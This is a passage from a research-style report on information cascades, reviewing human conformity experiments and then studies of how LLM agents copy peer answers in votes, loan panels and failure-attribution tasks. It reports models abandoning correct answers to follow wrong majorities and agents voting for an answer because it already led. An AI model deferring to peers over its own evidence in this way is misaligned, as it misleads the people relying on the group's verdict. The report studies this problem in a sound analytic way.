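The experiment showed the same tendency. When a wrong cascade broke and another followed, the new one was right about 21% of the time, averaged over the four versions of the experiment, but when a right cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time. Right cascades also lasted longer than wrong ones, for instance 8.3 votes compared with 5.5 in sequences of 40 with the better evidence.

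"Self-correcting" can still sound too optimistic, because the same figures mean that almost four in five broken wrong cascades formed again around the same wrong answer. This is partly due to the counting method, since a single vote for the old leader after a break is enough to count as a new cascade. Many groups would run out of voters before a right cascade replaced a wrong one. At 21% per break, the change would take nearly five breaks on average, and sequences of 20 contained only about three cascades each. With the weaker evidence and 40 people, the rate was 11%, or about nine breaks, and those sequences averaged 7.5 cascades.

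### People follow others less than would pay

Participants in other experiments were also reluctant to copy. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should*, pooled 13 experiments of this type and estimated from the data when following others would have earned participants more. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds of it being wrong were above 2 to 1, whereas an accurate decision-maker would have done so as soon as it was more likely wrong than right. When following others was the better choice, participants earned 53% of the possible payoff, which Weizsäcker describes as only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

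The size of the bias is disputed. According to the literature review in *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis with more data and a different method found the same bias, but smaller. A 2022 study found it only when a person's own evidence conflicted with what others had chosen, which is when the bias matters for a cascade.

The 2 to 1 rule makes the agent that uses it more likely to be wrong, but it helps everyone who votes later. Suppose each agent's evidence is right 60% of the time. An agent that sees a lead of two and has contrary evidence faces odds of 1.5 to 1 that its evidence is wrong, so it would do better to copy. Under the 2 to 1 rule, it votes with its own evidence, and agents start copying only at a lead of three. This lowers the chance of a wrong cascade from 30.8% to 22.9%. With the running example's accuracy of 0.7, the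 odds at a lead of two are already 2.3 to 1, so the rule changes nothing. Requiring stronger odds before copying protects a group mainly when everyone's evidence is weak.

People can also fail to account for overlap among earlier votes. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people chose at a time, each seeing only the choices from earlier rounds. People in later rounds should have subtracted some of what they saw, as in the earlier double-counting example. They rarely did, and on average they would have done better by ignoring the earlier choices altogether.

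Imitation can help when new evidence keeps arriving. Agranov and colleagues had groups of eight guess an urn's majority color over twenty rounds. In each round, every person got a new ball that had a 60% chance of being the majority color. Even when everyone could see everyone else's balls, people guessed better if they could also see each other's past guesses, which added no information about the urn. They relied on those guesses mostly when the balls seen so far were nearly balanced between colors and hard to tally. All the sessions without visible guesses took place online, compared with half of those with visible guesses, which slightly weakens the comparison. However, the online and in-person sessions with visible guesses gave very similar results.

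People who could see only their own balls and the others' guesses again did better than people who saw nothing from anyone else, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When everyone could also see all the balls, the larger groups did better, so the extra people had useful evidence that the others did not learn from their guesses.

### Quiz questions, where some people know and others guess

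Everyone in an urn experiment has evidence of known quality. On a factual question, some people know the answer, while others have no idea and therefore no evidence of their own to weigh against the tally. *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, by Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, tests the model of independents and majority followers in this situation.

In the 2011 run, 104 students at Hokkaido University, in two groups of about 52, answered 120 two-choice questions, such as whether a mosquito or a honeybee beats its wings faster. This gave 240 sequences. Each student first answered a question without seeing anyone else's vote, then answered it again each time they were shown more votes, starting with the last person's, then the last 5, 11 and 21, and finally the tally of everyone so far. Correct answers earned one yen each. The tally could mislead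 students. In a screenshot from the experiment, 22 people had chosen Beethoven as the composer of the "Pathétique" symphony and 9 had chosen Tchaikovsky, the correct answer.

The same people answered both ways, so their blind answers show how hard each question was for that group. Mori and colleagues assume that people either know the answer or guess with a 50% chance of being right, so if 70% answer correctly when blind, 40% know and 60% are guessing. The table shows how often the final tally had a wrong majority when everyone could see all earlier answers. It also includes a run with 120 students from Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2012), *Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment*, which leaves out some sequences that contradict the assumption about guessing. We calculated the last column from the formula for majority followers, with a coin toss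 at ties.

| Blind accuracy | Wrong majority, 2011 run | Wrong majority, further run | If guessers always followed the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–55% | 16 of 43 (37%) | 18 of 38 (47%) | 47% |
| 55–65% | 9 of 46 (20%) | 7 of 52 (13%) | 33% |
| 65–75% | 2 of 45 (4%) | 0 of 26 | 16% |
| Above 75% | 0 of 46 | 0 of 51 | almost none |

Wrong majorities therefore cluster on questions that few people can answer. At a blind accuracy of about 70%, as in the running example, only 2 of 71 sequences ended with a wrong majority. An earlier run in 2010, with 62 students and 100 questions, showed a similar pattern. Of the 52 sequences near 50% blind accuracy, 26 ended with a wrong majority, while none of the 27 easiest did.

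Except on the hardest questions, people also did clearly better than committed majority followers would, because guessers don't always join the majority. In the curve that Mori and colleagues fitted to the 2011 answers, a guesser who sees a 60% majority joins it about 64% of the time, and one who sees a 75% majority joins it 78% of the time. Even when the tally is unanimous, about 14% of guessers choose the other answer. Guessers are assumed to know nothing about the question, but their dissent still helps the group because a narrow wrong lead attracts fewer followers.

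### Misleading questions and lopsided tallies

The table leaves out 60 sequences from the 2011 run in which fewer than 45% of the group answered correctly without seeing earlier answers. Of these, 49 ended with a wrong majority. Mori and colleagues exclude them because something about the question was probably pushing people towards the wrong answer, which is the kind of shared error described in the earlier sections. The exclusion makes sense for studying how guessers copy, but anyone relying on a group's verdict will face such questions too.

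The blind majority had been wrong on all 60, so seeing earlier answers corrected 11 of them. That gain was offset on questions where more than 55% answered correctly when blind, because seeing earlier answers turned 11 right majorities into wrong ones. On the 43 near-even questions, a blind majority would have been close to a coin toss, and the sequential majority was wrong 16 times. So in this run, letting people see earlier answers didn't noticeably increase the number of wrong majorities. The result was worse in the 2010 run, where it corrected 3 wrong majorities and turned 6 right ones wrong.

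Majorities were much larger when people could see the tally. Across all 480 sequences in the 2011 and further runs, at least 85% of a group agreed on 30 questions when answering blind and on 288 when they could see the tally. The agreed answer was wrong in 3 of the 30 and in 58 of the 288. Among those 288, the largest majorities were wrong less often. The answer was wrong in 7 of the 113 cases where more than about 95% agreed, as in a 48 to 2 split, compared with 51 of the 175 where between 85% and 95% agreed.

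I wouldn't apply the 6% to other questions. The experimenters picked questions of middling difficulty, and the sequences are not independent samples because both groups in a run answered the same questions. But the comparison with the blind tallies uses the same people and questions. Near-unanimous majorities were almost ten times as common when people saw earlier answers, and their error rate roughly doubled.

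### What a million simulated voters add

The experiment had about fifty people per sequence, too few to show whether a wrong majority would last. Mori and colleagues found that wrong majorities became gradually more frequent as the share of guessers rose, with no visible threshold. They therefore put the fitted copying curve into a model and calculated the probability of every possible tally for up to a million voters.

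With 50 voters, the model reproduces the experiment well. As the number of voters grows, wrong majorities disappear from all but the hardest questions. The earlier threshold of 93.4% guessers corresponds to a blind accuracy of about 53%.

Even on easier questions, a wrong majority can take a long time to disappear. Suppose a question has a blind accuracy of 60%, but only 30% of the first fifty votes are correct. Using the model's average drift, we calculate that the right answer ties with the wrong one only after about 420 votes.

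All of this depends on people responding to a tally of a million as they do to a tally of fifty. The curve also has to be accurate for very lopsided tallies, where there is the least data, because slightly less dissent there would lower the threshold. The model treats each person as either knowing the answer or knowing nothing, and it uses one curve for all guessers and all questions. Mori and colleagues say that their conclusion relies heavily on the simulation and that they tested only university students.

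Cascades keep breaking in the urn experiments, where each person has evidence to fall back on and sees the order of earlier choices. Someone guessing on a quiz has no evidence and sees only totals, which may explain why the results appear to conflict. Whether an AI panel is more like the urn experiments or the quiz depends on whether its members can work out the answer for themselves.

### Paying less for popular answers

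In both the 2011 and further runs, the students also answered each question under a different payment rule, in which a correct answer earned more points the fewer people had chosen it, like betting odds at a racetrack. The safest strategy for someone who has no idea which answer is right is to choose each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This is the proportional copying described earlier, under which a wrong majority doesn't last. Mori and colleagues found that guessers as a group behaved this way unless the tally was very lopsided.

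The new rule had little effect on the number of wrong majorities after fifty or sixty votes. That number fell from 25 to 22 of 167 sequences in the further run, and from 26 to 18 of 177 in the 2011 run. But the rule made large majorities more trustworthy. In the further run, at least 85% of a group agreed on a wrong answer in 7 of 240 sequences, compared with 38 under the ordinary rule. The students always answered under the ordinary rule first and had already seen that tally when they answered under the new one, so the order may have affected the result.

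### Songs, and why popularity isn't truth

Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* concludes that social influence makes crowds less accurate when people answer in sequence. The quiz results suggest that the damage should depend on the mix of questions.

Music Lab, the best-known experiment on visible popularity, studied song preferences, which have no right answers. In the experiment, published by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in 2006, visitors to a website listened to unfamiliar songs and could download the ones they liked. Some saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and others saw no counts. The researchers ran several separate copies of the version with visible counts to see whether the same songs would succeed each time. Visible counts made success more unequal and harder to predict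 from one copy to the next.

Van de Rijt reanalyzed experiments of this kind and reported in 2019 that the distortions tend to correct themselves, with better options becoming more popular as more people choose. This fits the results from the urns and the quiz simulation.

In a song market, however, "better" songs are just the ones people choose more often when they can't see the counts, so correction means returning to that blind ranking. On a factual question the blind ranking can be wrong, as it was for those 60 sequences in the 2011 quiz. If the effects of copying had faded on those questions, the 11 groups that an early run of right answers had led to a correct majority would have gone back to the wrong answer.

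## Measuring how far an AI agent follows the answers it is shown

The chance of a lasting wrong consensus depends on how well agents answer when the visible majority is right and when it is wrong. This is fairly easy to measure for AI agents because researchers can ask the same model the same question in separate sessions, with no memory of its earlier answers.

### Three accuracies on the same questions

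The test can use the same kind of questions as the estimate of shared errors, and it needs a few hundred of them. The agent answers each one three times, in separate sessions. Once it sees no other answers, once it sees several answers from other agents that are all right, and once it sees the same number of answers that all give the same wrong option. The shares of correct answers are the blind accuracy q, the accuracy b under a right lead and the accuracy a under a wrong lead. Subtracting the earlier formula for a from the one for b gives the copying share:

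$$p = b - a$$

Suppose an agent answers 200 questions and gets 140 right when blind, 170 right when it sees a right majority and 70 right when it sees a wrong one. Then q = 0.70, b = 0.85 and a = 0.35, and the copying share p is 0.5. The same counts can be used to check whether the model fits. The agent lost half of its 140 right answers when it saw a wrong majority, and corrected half of its 60 wrong answers when it saw a right one. If an agent copies at the same rate on every question, both fractions will equal p.

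An agent that scores 140, 180 and 110 has a copying share of 0.35, but wrong majorities change only 21% of its right answers to wrong ones, while right majorities correct 67% of its wrong answers. If it copied 35% of the time on every question, its accuracy under a wrong lead would be 0.455, low enough for a wrong majority to last. Its measured accuracy is 0.55, high enough that a wrong lead tends to shrink as more agents vote. It is therefore better to put the measured a and b into the earlier formula for the risk of a wrong consensus, and to use p only as a summary. With 200 questions, the margin of error on 0.55 is about 7 points, so it would take a longer test to be confident that a is above one half.

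Agents sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to what their peers answered. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) asked four small models from 2024 a question, showed them responses from six simulated peers and asked again. Even when all six peers said they were unsure, the models changed 25% of their answers on average. Such changes happen whether the majority is right or wrong, so they largely cancel out in b − a, but they inflate a simple count of how often an agent changes its answer.

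The displayed answers are fixed in advance. Hashemi and colleagues point out that a signal supplied from outside doesn't create the feedback loop that a cascade needs. The test measures how one agent responds, which is only one part of what happens in a group.

### Right and wrong majorities pull unequally

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) measured all three accuracies for six models released in 2024. The table gives the results on a set of reasoning questions about dates. The last three columns are calculated from the others, and the losses and corrections are net figures.

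| Model | Blind | Shown right answers | Shown wrong answers | b − a | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 47.0% | 98.3% | 5.3% | 0.93 | 89% | 97% |
| Llama3-8B | 42.0% | 90.7% | 22.3% | 0.68 | 47% | 84% |
| Gemma2-9B | 56.3% | 90.0% | 43.3% | 0.47 | 23% | 77% |
| Gemma2-27B | 62.0% | 83.3% | 52.0% | 0.31 | 16% | 56% |
| Llama3-70B | 61.7% | 74.0% | 54.3% | 0.20 | 12% | 32% |
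| Qwen2-72B | 63.7% | 86.0% | 53.0% | 0.33 | 17% | 61% |

Only Qwen2-7B copied at close to the same rate on all questions. The other models copied much more often on questions they would have got wrong on their own, perhaps because they were less sure of those answers.

The results also depend on the task. On questions about cause and effect, Llama3-70B was right 64.4% of the time when it saw no other answers, 52.5% when it saw right answers and 73.8% when it saw wrong ones. It moved against the majority, which gives a negative copying share. A copying share measured on one kind of question may therefore be useless for another.

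Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, which seems to contradict the table. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the four models tested abandoned 62.9% of their initially correct answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers were split. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the peers were split. Unanimity therefore raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points but the rate of corrections by only 19.

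I don't think this comparison is quite fair, because the right answer was already ahead in the baseline. Three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer may already have prompted many of the corrections. Without the baseline, the difference is between 62.9% and 51.5%, and for Qwen2.5-7B it disappears (95.5% and 98.2%). Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which limits how much peers can help.

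A larger study found the opposite pattern. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2026. They used three question sets: MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects; GPQA, which has hard science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. On MMLU, with four unanimous peers, the average model lost 25% of its right answers and corrected 59% of its wrong ones. The figures were 59% and 70% on GPQA, and 80% and 95% on SimpleQA.

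Those rates, combined with the average blind accuracy of 37% on GPQA, imply that a is about 0.15 and b about 0.81, so the copying share is roughly two-thirds. This assumes that models never abandon a right answer after seeing right peers or correct a wrong answer after seeing wrong ones. But individual models differ widely. When shown four wrong peers, one model adopted their answer on 1.8% of the MMLU questions it had answered correctly, and another did so on 83.7%.

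### Larger majorities and harder questions

The models that Hussain and Nielbo tested responded to the size of the lead, unlike majority followers. The table shows how often the models switched from a right answer to their peers' wrong one.

| Answers shown | Wrong answer leads by | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 1 | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 2 | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
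| Four wrong | 4 | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

An agent like this needs testing with leads of several sizes, because testing it only with four unanimous peers would overstate how readily it follows a narrow lead early in a vote.

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) showed twelve open models from 2024 and 2025 the answers of up to ten peers. The tasks used pictures, such as choosing which of two squares matches a reference color. They kept only pictures that a model always got right when blind, so q is 1 and the copying share equals the probability of a wrong answer. For most models, this share kept rising up to ten wrong peers, in some cases to nearly 100%, while for a few larger models it levelled off after three or four. In one model that they examined more closely, the effect was markedly smaller when a fifth of the displayed answers were correct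 and almost disappeared when half were.

The best evidence on current models comes from *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026). They tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon on ten sentences, each with a missing word. Each model first filled in every blank 100 times without options, to show which words it preferred. It then chose among two words and two unrelated fillers, 100 times without seeing other answers and 100 times after seeing one, two, five or ten participants pick the word it had chosen less often.

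When both words were among the model's own preferences, one participant raised the share of choices for the less popular word by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. Going from five participants to ten made little difference. With ten participants, the average shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The copying share is higher than these shifts, because a model that already picks a word some of the time can't increase that word's share by as much.

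The shift was smaller for words that a model had never produced itself. With ten participants, the shift was 30 points if the word meant nearly the same as the model's favourite, and zero if the word meant something quite different. A test with absurd wrong answers would therefore make an agent look far more independent than it is.

The blanks have no correct answer, so none of these shifts is a mistake, and a model loses little by going along with others on a choice between near-synonyms. For factual questions, the evidence on 2026 models comes from smaller open models in Hussain and Nielbo's pool. When four peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3.6-35B switched to it on 3.4% of the MMLU questions and 43.8% of the SimpleQA questions it had first answered correctly. Gemma 4 26B switched on 9.2% for MMLU and 68.3% for SimpleQA.

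Models follow the answers they are shown more often when the questions are harder for them. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, Hussain and Nielbo found a correlation of −0.92 between average accuracy and the rate of adopting wrong answers. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found −0.777 for Llama-3-8B alone. A single copying share for a mixed set of questions will therefore be too high for the easy ones and too low for the hard ones, where a group most needs independent answers. The number of parameters a model used made no difference in Hussain and Nielbo's pool.

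*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) describes confidence as the main driver of herding, both an agent's confidence in its own answer and the confidence it perceives in its peers. The evidence on how peers' wording affects conformity is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that confident wording made models conform more. Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who claimed absolute certainty were less persuasive than peers who just gave the answer, in at least 21 of the 23 models. Adding a one-line reason made peers slightly more persuasive on average, though the reason was only a vague remark about the standard interpretation. The safest choice is to test the agent with the wording it will see in use.

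### When following the majority is reasonable

Whether an agent should follow a majority depends on how that majority came about. Suppose four peers say "yes", each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. An agent with equally good evidence for "no" faces odds of (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, in favour of "yes", so it should switch. But if the last three peers copied the first, the agent sees the same four answers with only one piece of evidence on each side, so it has no reason to switch.

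The same problem affects the three-accuracy test. The experimenter makes the majority wrong as often as it is right, but an agent in a new session can't know that. A low value of a therefore shows that a group of such agents would be at risk, but not that any of them reasons badly.

One can test how far an agent follows its peers by telling it how reliable they are and comparing its response with the correct calculation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, using a single fictitious adviser and models including Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. If it starts at 60%, its confidence should fall to 39%, so it should switch. Kumaran and colleagues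 found that the models gave far too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice.

Gemma 3 12B also showed the opposite bias, toward keeping its own first answer. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden, but 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing that answer gave the model no new evidence about the question, because the model had produced it. The test should therefore show an agent its own first answer only if the real procedure will do so.

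When an agent is shown a majority's answer, one can vary what it learns about its peers. A reasonable agent follows accurate peers more than inaccurate ones, and follows four peers that answered separately more than four that copied each other. It also ignores details that have no bearing on the truth. In the experiments by Bellina and colleagues, most models conformed more after learning that other participants would see their answer, and they conformed more to peers from their own group even when the group was an arbitrary letter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses the same kind of test with groups called Blue and Green, and also labels peers as humans or AI assistants, or by model family. An agent that follows peers of its own color more is copying too much, because color is unrelated to accuracy, though model family might be related to it.

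Ignoring peers can also reduce accuracy. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a central agent combined its verdict on a news claim with those of six others, using a formula with fixed weights. With GPT-4o, the central verdict was right 69% of the time if the agent ignored its own view, 77% if it ignored the others, and 82% if it gave its own view three times as much weight as each of theirs. The standard errors could be as large as 9 points, so the difference between 77% and 82% may be noise, but the other models' best results also mostly came at the three-to-one weighting.

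### Why "think independently" is a limited remedy

Hussain and Nielbo measure Resistance, the share of its right answers that an agent keeps when its peers are wrong, and Receptivity, the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. An instruction to think independently is meant to raise Resistance. The closest prompt they tested described the model as a confident, independent expert who shouldn't defer to others just because they agreed. On MMLU, it raised Resistance by 4.5 points and lowered Receptivity by 9.5.

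Four other methods that asked for an immediate answer also raised one score and lowered the other. Asking models to reconsider the question on its merits raised Resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered Receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo tried to avoid this problem with an instruction to change an answer only if the model could identify a specific reason why the others were right, but it still raised Resistance by 4.9 points and lowered Receptivity by 10.7. When average Resistance is plotted against average Receptivity, these methods and the no-instruction baseline fall close to a single downward line on all three sets of questions.

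The agent has only its own answer and its peers' assertion to go on. An instruction can change how much weight it gives to each, but a wrong majority looks the same to the agent as a right one, so an instruction that makes it discount wrong majorities makes it discount right ones too.

Whether the independent-expert instruction is worth using depends on how often the majority is wrong. For an agent with a blind accuracy of 0.7, the instruction would raise a by 0.7 × 4.5, or about 3.2 points, and lower b by 0.3 × 9.5, or about 2.9. The agent gains only if the majorities it sees are wrong at least about 48% of the time, which should be rare in a competent group. The group may gain even when the agent doesn't, because independent votes help later agents.

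Asking models to work through the question before answering raised both Resistance (by 7.2 points) and Receptivity (by 9.6) on the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. The derivation gives the agent evidence that doesn't come from its peers. The instruction had no clear effect on the other 37 subjects, and on GPQA and SimpleQA it again raised Resistance but lowered Receptivity. On GPQA, the models probably couldn't complete the derivations reliably.

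Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the general pattern, but someone who knew only the criterion sorted 56 of the 57 the same way. The gain in Receptivity could be anything from 0.4 to 19.2 points. Their other conditions switched off the models' thinking modes where possible, so an agent that normally reasons before it answers may already have part of this benefit.

Reasoning helped less in the study by Qu and colleagues. When all peers gave the same wrong answer, asking the small models to think step by step cut the share of right answers they abandoned from 63.9% to 36.5%. But step-by-step reasoning also made the models less likely to accept corrections. The models reasoned both before and after seeing their peers' answers, and their earlier reasoning stayed in view. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model whose early reasoning was wrong may have continued with it, even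 when every peer gave the right answer.

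## What happens when AI agents answer one after another

Tests of single agents can't show what copying does to a group, because the experimenters choose the answers each agent sees. To measure that, researchers need to test whole groups, ideally several on the same task, because a single group can't show how much its outcome depended on luck in the first few answers.

### Early choices and lasting popularity

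Hashemi and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, the song study from the first section. It was an AI version of Music Lab with 168,480 agents, each of which read the lyrics of four of the 48 songs. A music generator wrote the songs for the experiment, so the models probably knew nothing about them from training.

Each of 13 models had one blind group and sixteen groups of 720 agents that saw their own group's counts. Eight of these sixteen groups saw the titles in random order (weak influence), and the other eight saw the most recommended songs first (strong influence). The agents in a group ran on the same model but had different personas, each with an age, gender, country and favourite genres.

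Groups of the same model ended up with different hits. Among the eight models that answer without reasoning first, a song's share of recommendations differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points between two strongly influenced groups, which is more than the average song's share of 2.1%. Two such groups therefore overlapped in only about 30% of their recommendations, compared with about 93% for two blind groups of the same size.

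To measure how far a group moved from its model's blind choices, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{blind}}}$$

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in the influenced group. It is zero when the shares match the blind ones. Under strong influence it averaged 1.19. If the logarithms are natural, a group that spread its recommendations evenly over all 48 songs when blind would reach this figure by giving them all to about 15 songs.

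The models' average divergence was about nine times that of people in the original Music Lab under weak influence, and about four times under strong influence. The ratio falls because people moved much further from their blind choices once the list was sorted by popularity. Unlike most of the models, people also favoured songs near the top of a randomly ordered list, so part of the human effect under strong influence probably comes from the order of the list.

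Early agents had a large effect on later ones. The table gives results under strong influence for ten of the models and for people. The score is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several capability tests. The other columns give correlations between songs' shares of recommendations for models, and of downloads for people.

| Population | Capability score | Influenced groups and blind group | First 30 agents and all later agents |
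|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted those of the next 690 almost perfectly, while the same model's blind choices hardly predicted them. With GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the early and blind choices predicted later choices about equally well, because they were much alike. The early choices were a better predictor than the blind ones for all 13 models under strong influence and for 12 under weak influence. For people, this was true only under strong influence. Under weak influence,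 where people saw counts on an unsorted page, the blind ranking predicted later downloads far better than the first 30 listeners did (correlations of 0.74 and 0.32).

Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether groups correct themselves, by comparing each group's first and second halves with the blind ranking. In 15 of the 16 human groups, the second half was closer to the blind ranking. Some AI groups moved closer and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was near zero. That is worrying for Gemma 3 4B, which had drifted far from its blind choices, but much less worrying for a model that stayed near them. The AI groups stopped at 720 agents, so they might have corrected themselves if they had continued.

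No song was the correct choice, so the experiment can't measure how often a group ends up wrong. Each agent could also read only four songs, so agents might never read a song with few recommendations. When agents could read twelve, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. An agent in a yes/no vote always considers both answers, so popularity may have less effect there.

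The comparison with people is also rough. People listened to a different set of songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and chose how many to try. Each AI group used only one model, and even the blind AI groups concentrated on fewer songs than people did.

### How the order of agents changes a verdict

Loan decisions are closer to the votes discussed in this report, since they end in a yes or a no. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, gave four agents the roles of risk manager, data scientist, regulator and consumer advocate. Each agent saw a loan application and everything the earlier agents had written about it, and the last agent decided. The 5,760 applications covered every combination of a few incomes, credit scores, loan sizes, ages, names and visa types. Bajaj and colleagues ran all 24 orders of the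 four roles with two of the models.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Agreement among agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | about 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | over 99.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | over 99.9% |

These approval rates come from the paper's appendix, and its main text gives narrower ranges. Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did.

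The figures for Llama 3.1 70B are good evidence of copying. At least 21.7% of the applications, or about 1,250, must have received different decisions in the orders with the lowest and highest approval rates. If the agents agreed almost every time in both orders, then on most of those applications the same four roles all approved in one order and all refused in the other. A bank that ran only one order would see four agents agree and could not tell that another order would have reversed the decision.

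The study doesn't show how often the agents were wrong. Bajaj and colleagues report that the small model's agents corrected 20% of errors and the large models' agents corrected less than 0.1%, but they don't define an error or a correction. They also say they weren't trying to establish a single correct lending rule, and they don't report the accuracy of the final decisions.

In another test, the four agents judged each application separately, and a fifth agent running on the same model acted as a judge and combined their verdicts. This removed the effect of order. With Llama 3.1 70B, the approval rate was 81.7%, close to the average over the 24 orders. With the 3B model, the judge approved 98.3% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. So even when agents vote without seeing each other's votes, combining the votes poorly can produce a useless verdict. Counting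 the four votes would have avoided relying on that judge.

Showing agents the votes already cast is a smaller change that also helps early leaders. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 work together on the hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond. At each step, an agent could propose a new answer or vote for an existing one. A new answer cancelled all votes and restarted the voting. Agents could always read each other's answers, but in the standard version they couldn't see each other's votes.

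The agent that received the first vote won on 54.1% of questions when votes were hidden and on 67.8% when they were visible. Some agents explained their choice by saying that an answer already had the majority.

These percentages measure how often the first leader won, and Tian and colleagues don't report accuracy with visible votes. The change may have done little harm, because each model except Claude Sonnet 4 gets about 85% of these questions right alone, so several of the competing answers will often give the same option. When they do, following the first vote can change which explanation wins but not the verdict. The same increase would matter more on a yes/no question, where every vote for a rival is a vote for the opposite verdict.

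### Reading other agents' opinions before voting

The clearest test of whether seeing other opinions harms a verdict comes from *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), a study of failures in systems of several AI agents. The agents themselves had to work out which part of the system caused the failure. Each agent reviewed its own work and that of the others, wrote a report and then voted privately. In a second version, each agent also read a summary of everyone's reports before voting. The summary listed each agent's suspects and identified any part that more than one agent had flagged.

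The study used three sets of failures. Who&When has 121 real failures of teams of two to four agents. RehabTeam is a simulated clinic with planted faults, sometimes several at once. TradingAgents is a simulated investment firm of twelve agents, with one planted fault per case. A verdict counted as right only if it named exactly the parts at fault.

| Failures | Model | Right, own report only | Right, after reading all reports | Unanimous, own report only | Unanimous, after reading all reports |
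|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 58% | 27% | 57% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 48% | 50% | 23% | 69% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 50% | 46% | 36% | 73% |
| RehabTeam | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 58% | 39% | 69% |
| RehabTeam | GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 45% | 10% | 62% |
| RehabTeam | GPT-OSS 20B | 31% | 32% | 31% | 79% |
| TradingAgents | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% | 0% | 55% |
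| TradingAgents | GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% | 0% | 43% |
| TradingAgents | GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% | 4% | 30% |

Unanimous votes became more common in all nine combinations, but accuracy fell significantly only on TradingAgents. There, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, reading the reports turned about half of all verdicts from right to wrong and, according to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, corrected none. With GPT-OSS 20B, accuracy fell by 12.7 points.

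In TradingAgents, unlike the other two sets, a data feed distracted the agents by reporting financial results from after the date of the simulation. This was odd but harmless, and most agents mentioned it in their reports. An agent voting from its own report alone usually named the fault it thought most serious, which was nearly always the planted one. After reading that many others had flagged the analyst who used the feed, agents often added that analyst to their vote. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of votes kept the real culprit and added an innocent part.

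The agents therefore copied others without giving up their own view, because a vote could name several parts. This exact failure can't occur in a yes/no vote, where an agent has to choose one answer. But something similar could happen if all the agents notice the same striking but irrelevant clause in a contract and then read that everyone else noticed it too.

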